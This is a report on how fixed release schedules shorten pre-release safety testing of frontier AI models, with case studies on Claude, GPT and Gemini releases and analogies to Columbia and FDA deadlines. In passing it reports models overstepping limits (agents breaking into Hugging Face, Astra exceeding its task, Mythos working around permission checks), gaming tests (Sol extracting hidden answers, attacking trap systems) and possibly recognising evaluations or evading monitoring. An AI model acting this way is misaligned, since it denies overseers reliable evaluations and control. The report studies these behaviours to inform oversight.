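# Time for Safety Testing Before AI Models Are Released on Fixed Schedules

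## How a new model version is tested and released

Pre-release safety testing examines what a new AI model can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold, while its developer can still change or withhold it. This report covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Developers release new versions quickly. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Each version needs days or weeks of skilled testing, and the planned release date often determines how much of it gets done.

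### From training to public release

A developer trains a model in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large body of text and other data, much of it from the internet. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant, which includes teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Engineers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training, so testers can start before training ends. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so shows what the model can do when it does not refuse. A system card is the document in which a developer reports its tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 gives results from the final checkpoints unless it notes otherwise. These results are the clearest evidence, but they arrive last because a final checkpoint exists only once training is over, and by then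 the release may be close.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went through the later stages in the summer of 2026. During a cybersecurity test, other OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models can evidently do damage during testing, before they are released. Astra had no part in the break-in, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

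Internal deployment usually comes next. The company's own staff start to use the model, often as a coding agent that runs commands on company computers. The public does not see this stage, but a model can take unauthorised actions inside the company as well as outside it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI required a set of "blocking" tests of the model's conduct, and then a first period of restricted use, before wide internal use of Astra. Internal use also provides evidence about how a model behaves. Anthropic monitored its internal deployment of Mythos 5.1, the form of Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, and caught the model working around safety filters or faulty permission checks in fewer than one in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored. A test of a few hundred runs would probably have missed behaviour that rare.

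A developer can give a model to selected partners before a public release, or instead of one. OpenAI began with a limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. It limited the release at the US government's request and planned to open the model to everyone within weeks, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed on 9 July. In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because the model's abilities had grown so much, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

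Public release makes a model available to customers or the general public, and it can also be partial. OpenAI released Astra to a limited number of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days, according to its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, but only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and is open to all, whereas organisations must apply for Mythos. Because developers release a model together with its safeguards, a test result applies to the combination of model and safeguards that the testers used.

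Testing can continue after release, and it sometimes corrects earlier results. On 22 September, OpenAI changed Astra's published scores on a set of health tests because it had configured the earlier run wrongly. But outside testers who can start only after release are at a disadvantage, and people are already using the model by the time they find any problems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that the safeguards on a commercial model can hide its real abilities, and that limits on the number of requests can leave testers with too few runs for sound statistics.

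### What the tests look for

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, especially what it could help malicious users do. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) gives the standard examples, which are help with cyberattacks and with biological weapons. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation, and it takes prompts, tools, repeated attempts and sometimes further training. High scores also need checking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model had seen the material in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws.

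Safeguard tests measure how well a model's protections against misuse work. These protections include training the model to refuse harmful requests and using separate programs, called classifiers, to screen requests and answers. Testers typically try jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a refusal. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

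Other tests, which developers usually call alignment evaluations, examine the model's own conduct. Testers give the model a task and a chance to cheat or overstep its instructions, then watch what it does. OpenAI gave models some of its hardest hacking tasks, along with security systems they could attack instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the original conditions, and Astra never did. A clean result calls for caution because a model may recognise that it is being tested. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to Astra's system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

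In red-teaming, people try to make the model fail in any way they can find, and developers now use AI models as attackers too. In one of OpenAI's tests, the attacker adapts over several turns of conversation, and the model succeeds only if it withstands every one of a given number of attempts. More attempts can lower the score but not raise it, which is one reason a test's result should be reported with the time and computing power used.

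### Who does the testing

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house and also considered outside testers' findings when it judged the risks and decided on the launch. In-house teams know the model best, but they work for the company that wants to release it.

A few private organisations provide outside assessments. METR studies how far models can work on their own, including on AI research. Apollo Research looks for deception and hidden aims, and SecureBio specialises in biological risk. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remained low, and that METR also reported on the next version.

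Outside tests can also reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. Astra attacked nothing in OpenAI's trap, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found that it went beyond its task in a minority of cases, even when the testers had spelled out the limits. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* mentions simulated attacks on the software supply chain among those actions. The tests were different, so the results don't contradict each other, but OpenAI's result alone would have given too favorable a view of the model.

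Outside testers depend on the developer for everything they work with, which Charnock and colleagues divide into access to the model itself, information about it, and time. Testers with the least access can only send prompts and read the answers, while those with the most can inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it. Deeper access lets testers find more, but it also raises the risk of leaks. How useful any access is depends on how much time testers have to use it.

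The American counterpart of UK AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before and after public release. It had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements in 2024, and a spokesperson confirmed that these continue under updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration had until then kept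 its distance from such oversight. The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* identifies Anthropic's Mythos as the immediate cause of the change. NIST referred to "voluntary product improvements" and mentioned neither a minimum testing time nor any power to stop a release.

CAISI is also small, with a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November 2026, it had a new name (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI), had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

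UK AISI has typically tested models before their public release, but in September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Testing in sequence takes longer than testing at the same time, so if the release date does not move, the second body has less time to test.

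### Testing time and time limits

The evaluation window is the time between testers first getting a model close to the final version and the decision to deploy it. Active testing time is the part of that window in which testers are working on the model, and it can be much shorter. Suppose a developer gives testers a model on 1 March and decides on its release on 15 March. The window is two weeks. If the testers lose access for three days and must submit their findings two days before the decision, they have nine days of active testing. Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers have often had less than that, days rather than weeks. In a staged release, the length of the window depends on which decision it is measured to, because internal use, a partner preview and public release each involve a separate decision. The window may be long before public release but very short before internal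 use.

A gate is a decision point that a model cannot pass until a stated condition is met and a named body approves it. Much testing happens without a gate, so its results are only advisory, and the company can release the model even if testers report a worrying result.

Fixed release dates and review periods are different kinds of time limit, but people often confuse them, partly because both can be the same number of days. A fixed release date sets the latest day on which a model should be in use. A company's launch date is one example. The Pentagon's order of January 2026 has a similar effect, since it gives the military 30 days from a model's public release to deploy it. A review period is time that a rule or agreement gives outside testers before release, ending on a set day. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that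 under a US executive order of June 2026, the government asks participating developers for access to certain models for up to 30 days before trusted partners first get them. The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the partner release, which may come well before the public release.

A waiting period sets a minimum time before anyone may use a model, whatever the tests show. An example would be a rule that no government agency could adopt a model until 30 days after its public release. The Pentagon's order also counts 30 days from public release, but it has the opposite effect. A waiting period allows time for testing but does not require it. Unless there is also a gate, the model can go into use when the period ends, even if its tests are only half done.

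A fixed release date becomes a problem when it arrives while testers still need to repeat runs or investigate an odd result. The developer can move the date, as OpenAI did when it delayed parts of Astra's release to strengthen and test its safeguards. It can keep the date but give fewer users access. Or it can release the model on the evidence it has and postpone or drop the remaining tests. Which option does the developer choose, and who has the authority to decide?

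## How long testers have had with recent models

Outside testers have usually had between a few days and four weeks with a new frontier model before its release. Among the published figures from 2025 and 2026, the shortest is UK AISI's three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, and the longest is METR's four weeks with GPT-5. Many developers publish no figure.

Companies announce when they release a model but seldom when they decided to release it, so the time from first access to release is only an upper limit on the evaluation window. Active testing time may be shorter still. Testers may also learn less about the released model from a week with an early checkpoint than from three days with the final version.

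Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published testing times up to April 2026. Chen compiled it with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked the results, so it is a weaker source than the system cards and METR reports it quotes. It leaves out every model without a published testing time, and Chen warns that the models it includes may not represent the industry.

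### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model about seven months later, in March 2023. It did not say how long any one expert had access. According to Chen, outside testers worked on successive snapshots of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, so the testers had about ten weeks before the launch and continued testing after it.

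Some testers had much less time by that autumn. METR had 12 days with o1-mini, which it received on 28 August 2024, and 6 days with o1-preview, which it received on 3 September. It stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the launch. In February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 a week before release and described the tests it ran as preliminary. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same month, and METR did most of its work on that model in one week.

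### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and wrote that OpenAI had recently given its staff and outside groups "just days" for evaluations. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

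The sources also complained about the quality of the tests. OpenAI had committed to specialised tests for misuse, such as help with biological weapons. These tests can require further training of the model on custom data. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee criticised OpenAI for testing checkpoints instead of the versions it released.

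OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. OpenAI also pointed out that no standard required the extra training, and said it followed best practices and documented them openly.

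The published figures support the newspaper's account only in part. The following week, OpenAI released o3, the story's main subject, together with the smaller o4-mini. Chen quotes two figures for METR's work on the pair, 15 days from OpenAI and "only three weeks" from METR. The two agree if OpenAI was counting working days. Either figure is longer than METR had with o1 or GPT-4.5, but the newspaper's sources may have been describing other testers. The comparison with GPT-4 is also inexact, because the six months cover a whole testing programme and METR's three weeks cover one organisation's work.

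OpenAI may have been right that the o3 checkpoints were nearly identical, but that can't be assumed for every model. When Anthropic tested several checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, some did better on biological and chemical weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic therefore counted the highest score that any checkpoint had reached, which an outside tester with a single early checkpoint can't do.

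### Published windows in 2025 and 2026

The table below lists the time between first access and release separately from the time testers spent working. The dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, come from METR's own timeline. The entries for Opus 4.6 come mainly from Anthropic's system card, and those for GPT-5.6 Sol from METR (2026) and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Most of the others rely on Chen's quotations. "Not given" means that the source in the last column has no figure.

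| Model and release | Outside tester | First access to release | Active testing time | Version tested | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not given | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Not given | Chen |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Less than a week | Early snapshot | Chen |
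| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | About two weeks | 10 days to a preliminary report | Early checkpoint, then the one OpenAI called final | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 11 days | 8 days | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | Not given | One-week window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | Not given | Chen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | Not given | 3 working days | Early snapshot; UK AISI later confirmed its findings for the final model | Anthropic |
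| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not given; preliminary tests only | An early checkpoint and one more | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | Not given | One-week windows | Not given | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not given | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | Chen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June 2026 (limited release) | METR | Not given | Not given | Final checkpoint | METR |
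| GPT-5.6 Sol | SecureBio | Not given | Not given | Several checkpoints; results for the launch candidate | SecureBio |

Comparisons are safest when the tester and developer are the same. METR had 6 to 12 days with OpenAI's o1 models, three weeks with GPT-5 and about two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Neither series shows a steady trend, and there are too few cases to say much about the industry.

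GPT-5 is the clearest evidence that testers' time with new models has not steadily declined. METR received access four weeks before release. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quotes METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, as saying that the increased access, along with better methods, had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". This is also the only case in the table where access is known to have reached the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations, though the active testing was shorter.

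METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how quickly a two-week testing period can pass. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 10 November, OpenAI answered METR's most important questions about how it had trained and used the model. On 11 November, it told METR to treat the 7 November checkpoint as final. On 12 November, it warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected all its reported results after this warning, except those it clearly labelled as coming from an early checkpoint. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, though it may have added results before publishing on 19 November.

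The earlier days were still useful because METR had used them to study failed runs and find faulty tasks. But it could not complete a like-for-like comparison of different scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. It also examined only 81 transcripts of the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and hoped to cover all its main tests in future.

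The rush probably didn't matter much for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds half the time. It estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for this model. Even when METR counted the model's cheating as success and removed the faulty tasks, the estimate rose only to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. A short test can support a decision when the result is far below the danger level. The decision was less clear-cut for Opus 4.6 three months later.

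### The Claude Opus 4.6 case

Anthropic's system card describes what three outside bodies did with Opus 4.6, including the one that reached no conclusion.

UK AISI had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It mainly tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it internally for that work, and it found no sabotage. Opus 4.6 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. The lower rate doesn't mean it was worse at recognising tests, because when UK AISI asked it which of two conversations was an evaluation, it chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either older model.

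UK AISI acknowledged that it had tried a limited number of scenarios, all about safety research, and that its tests might miss sabotage that was very rare or that happened only when the model was confident it would not be detected. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final model. This largely resolves the concern about testing an early snapshot, but the tests were no broader than before.

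Apollo Research received one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January, less than two weeks before the release on 5 February. According to Chen, Apollo said it had less time to test than those dates suggest. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. UK AISI had seen few such remarks, perhaps because it used different scenarios or a different snapshot. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial new experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to count its testing as evidence for or against the model.

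Anthropic published this statement, called the work inconclusive and released the model. Apollo did not say whether it had asked for more time, or whether Anthropic would have given it. A reader who saw only that Apollo had tested the model before release would have wrongly assumed that Apollo had reached a conclusion.

CAISI had one-week testing windows and learned more than Apollo did. It tested the model on hundreds of hacking challenges, in sessions that could last several days, and found previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software. A week was enough to establish that the model could do something potentially dangerous, but Apollo had the harder job of determining whether good behaviour in a test would carry over to real use.

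Anthropic disclosed that its own testers, also "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 itself to debug the evaluation software and analyse results. A misaligned model could in principle have tampered with the tests meant to catch it. Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but acknowledged that staff on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

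The slowest tests, which involve human experts, had to start before the final model existed. Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot and relied on automated tests to argue that the released model had similar abilities. In one of these trials, biologists with access to the model planned how to reconstruct a difficult virus. They had three days and scored 0.52 on average, while participants in the trial for Opus 4.5 were given four days and scored 0.61. Anthropic noted that the extra day might explain some of the difference, but it is hard to tell how much.

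This matters more because Opus 4.6 was not far below Anthropic's danger thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could completely replace a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Opus 4.6 had reached most of the scores that Anthropic had previously used to rule this out, so the company relied mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could do the job. Because of the uncertainty, Anthropic also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It published that report on 10 February, five days after the release, and METR (2026) reviewed it in March. By then, the public and METR's reviewers could influence only later decisions.

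Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on system cards, thought Anthropic was right to release the model. But in *Claude Opus 4.6* he argued that the company's process was "breaking down" and was not on track to give reliable answers for a future Opus 5. That seems fair. Nothing in the system card suggests that Opus 4.6 was too dangerous to release, but the evidence left little room for error, and there would be less room with a more capable model.

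### Releases since June 2026

Less has been published about testing times for models after GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a helpful-only version and access to the model's raw reasoning. This was good access by past standards, but METR gave no dates for it, and SecureBio's summary gave no dates either.

METR could not get a reliable measurement because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and considered neither number robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but based this partly on test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress.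 More time might have helped METR redesign its tasks, but outsiders cannot judge that without knowing how long it had. METR also warned that a future model may look better behaved only because it has learned to evade monitoring. More time alone would not solve this problem, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to find out.

SecureBio tested Sol's biological abilities before the limited release but assessed its biological safeguards only afterwards. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best systems on the same test refuse more than 90%. The late result mattered less than it would have after a full public launch.

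METR lists its evaluations in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, and the list shows one sign of improvement. METR published its report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after the model's launch. Its reports on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5 are dated the day each model was released, so METR must have finished most of its work beforehand.

The same list has no report on Claude Fable 5 or 5.2, GPT-6 Astra or 6.2 Astra, or Gemini 4. Chen's compilation ends before they came out, so neither source gives a testing time for any of them. Outsiders may still have tested them. UK AISI examined Astra, and METR provided findings on Mythos 5.1 that are also missing from its list. CAISI's agreement with Google DeepMind would have allowed CAISI to test Gemini 4 before release without having to publish how long it had.

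Developers control much of what becomes public. METR worked on both GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its reports. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and did not change its conclusions because of it, but acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on non-public information. Companies also have a reason to publicise a long testing period and omit a short one. However, Anthropic reported that UK AISI had only three days and that Apollo did not reach a conclusion, so a missing figure does not prove that the testing period was short.

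### Developers' own testing time

Even when an outside test is short, others may have examined the model too. Anthropic tested snapshots of Opus 4.6 throughout its training and also drew on trial use by its own staff and some outside users. OpenAI reported "multiple weeks" of strengthening GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards and searching them for weaknesses.

Computing power also complicates the comparison. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests without a redesign for each one. That much computing would take about three days on 10,000 such chips. The best attack the search found succeeded in 10% of hacking tasks before OpenAI added protections and in none afterward. Few outside testers could run a search on that scale, and none could change the safeguards and try again.

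## How a fixed release date shortens testing

Testers can't start on the final version of a model until training ends. If training runs late and the company keeps its release date, testing loses those days. Suppose a company plans 120 business days to train a model and 20 to test it, and training takes 12 days longer than planned. That 10% overrun is ordinary in engineering, but it leaves testers 8 days instead of 20.

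Any repairs also have to fit into those eight days. Suppose testers spend five days on the first round of tests and find a way around the safeguards, which engineers then need two days to fix. The testers have one day left. They can probably confirm that the original attack no longer works, but they can't repeat the whole first round, even though a fix can change how the model behaves elsewhere. With 20 days, they could have run every test again and still had eight days left.

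A late start therefore does the most harm when the tests find a problem. If the model happens to have no serious flaw, the launch goes well after 8 days of testing, and the company may decide that 8 days is enough next time.

Testers can partly make up for a short schedule by starting on earlier checkpoints, but problems found late still disrupt their work. METR was two days from sending its preliminary report when OpenAI warned it that a bug might have affected the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max checkpoint.

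A deadline can also affect how people judge the results they already have. A tester who gets an odd result on the last day can ask for a delay, which everyone will notice, or decide, without being told to, that the result is probably harmless.

### What fixes the date

Competition is the reason people give most often. The Financial Times report of April 2025 described OpenAI as racing to keep its lead, and *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* mentions new Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek. Events also influence release dates. OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference in 2024. Business customers may plan their own products around a promised model, and a contract can specify a delivery date.

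Executives also promise release dates in public, where investors hear them. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that Gemini 3.5 Pro would arrive in June 2026. It had not appeared by early September, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026), and Meta's chief AI officer posted "gemini who?" on X. A public promise doesn't always bind a company, but the delay drew some ridicule and led industry insiders to ask whether Google could still catch up.

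News that Google would move to monthly releases came with its second-quarter results. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* interpreted the move as an effort to match competitors. In autumn 2026, Google DeepMind released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, which the software developer Simon Willison lists as Hydrogen, Argon, Carbon and Neon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Neon, released on 18 November, was slightly more capable than Carbon and cost about 17% less per task.

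Four models in seven weeks is about one every two weeks. An evaluation of 20 business days takes four weeks, so a team that gave each model the full period would always have two evaluations under way. Some of these models may have needed much less testing, since a small improvement on a tested model doesn't change everything about it. Still, a tester who falls behind on one version has little time to catch up before the next.

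AI development may speed up further. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Agents can also speed up testing, but a trial in which biologists spend several days on a task still takes just as long. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

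### The GPT-4o launch

The best-documented case of a launch date shortening AI safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, a set of internal rules for testing models for catastrophic risks. That July, The Washington Post cited three people familiar with the matter who said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the new tests to meet a date set by the company's leaders. The testers fitted the tests into one week, despite complaints from employees.

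OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before those tests began. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. The early planning gives some idea of what staff expected, and the employees themselves expected the model to pass. It doesn't prove the tests were a formality, because companies often book events they can cancel.

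A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests, though he acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to work. Because the team expected to be short of time, it held dry runs in the weeks before the launch and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the internal advisory group that reviews the results to expect little time for analysis.

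In April, the team had agreed on a fallback with OpenAI's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The plan was sensible because it let the company keep its date without committing to the newest model, but it depended on the testers finding any problem within the week and the advisers recognising it in the time left.

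The single week covered only the Preparedness Framework tests. Outside red-teaming, which involved more than 100 people according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, had begun about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners and had held back some multimedia features for further safety work. It also promised to allow more time in future. The Financial Times report of sharp cuts in testing time came less than a year later.

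The short tests of GPT-4o led to no known disaster. Evidence on whether deadlines make safety decisions worse has to come from fields with longer records.

### The space station date and the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 as it returned to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board devoted part of its report to schedule pressure, in particular NASA's plan to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 on 19 February 2004.

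NASA adopted the plan in 2001, when the station was late and over budget and the agency needed to regain the trust of the White House and Congress. The date was realistic then, but technical problems grounded the shuttle fleet in the summer of 2002, and other flights fell behind schedule. Managers moved several of the flights before Node 2 but kept the final date, so NASA had to prepare and launch 10 flights in less than 16 months.

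To save time, managers reduced the scope of some tests, ran more tasks in parallel, planned work over the holidays and arranged for a third shift. They also skipped or postponed some tests that they had previously called requirements. NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the target date. By December 2002, the programme itself estimated that Node 2 would launch one to two months late, but NASA had not changed the official target and was still taking extra risks to meet it.

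The board also described how the schedule may have affected a safety decision. In October 2002, foam from the same part of the tank had hit a booster rocket on another shuttle. For the first time, managers did not classify this kind of foam loss as an in-flight anomaly, the more serious category. They ordered an analysis but set its due date after the next launch, and the deadline later slipped past Columbia's launch too. While Columbia was in orbit, managers worried about how the new foam strike would affect the next flight's schedule.

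The board concluded only that the countdown "may have begun to influence" managers' decisions, including the one about the October strike. Foam had been coming off the tanks since the early 1980s, and NASA had grown used to it long before anyone chose the Node 2 date. The board also investigated just one accident, knowing how it ended, so its work can't show how often schedule pressure leads to harm.

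The Columbia case is very close to an AI launch, though, in how people lose testing time. The end date was fixed, earlier work ran late, and managers made up some of the lost time by cutting tests. No single cut seemed decisive. The board wrote that such small risks add up until managers no longer know the total.

*NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes Admiral Harold Gehman, chairman of the board that investigated the accident, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure and every worker reported a lot of it. The board concluded that the evidence supported the workers. An AI company's assurance that its testers had enough time is therefore weak evidence unless the testers say so too.

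### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Researchers have measured the effect of deadlines most directly at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees that help fund the agency's reviews, and in return the FDA works to deadlines. By 2008, it was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

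Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first major study of the results of the FDA's approval deadlines in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Harvard News Office (2008) quotes them as finding that the deadlines sped up approval but that "many drugs are approved right up against the deadline". Of the drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A problem counted as severe if the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, which the FDA uses for serious dangers.

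The FDA immediately disputed the study. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers, and that one of its officials said the vast majority of new drugs are approved at or just before the deadline. If so, these approvals are the norm rather than a rushed minority. But the study put only 88 of 314 drugs in that group, so the two sides evidently counted differently.

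Carpenter admitted some of the errors the FDA had found, including four or five missing black-box warnings, but said the agency's records had gaps too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that his corrected figures were 15% for the 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% for the other 226.

Researchers often express such a difference as an odds ratio. The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's, so a ratio of 1 means the groups do not differ. The published percentages imply an odds ratio of about 5 before the correction and a little over 3 afterwards. They also imply that only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second had severe problems, so a few missing warnings make a large difference to the ratio.

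A larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. After the deadlines took effect, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month, when its deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had dropped almost twelvefold. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from 12 months to 10, approvals began to cluster around the tenth month instead, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

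Carpenter and colleagues compared the later safety records of 337 drugs, allowing for differences such as the disease treated and the novelty of the drug. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for withdrawal for safety reasons. They suspected that reviewers under pressure had less time for the last stages, such as deciding on labels and warnings.

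This link is less certain than the effect on timing. Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had challenged the 2008 study, reanalysed the later one with Schick and Lanthier. Their paper, *Time Enough for Safety*, reported that the data contained clear errors and that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had corrected these and accounted for other plausible explanations.

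The most obvious alternative explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. More of them would still be under review as the deadline approached, and they might cause more problems no matter who approved them or when. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), published in the medical journal JAMA, partly fits this explanation. It covered 222 drugs and other treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, but those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate. The quick reviews were probably the easy ones. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this objection by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs that had spent a similar time under review before 1992, when there was no deadline, and the link remained.

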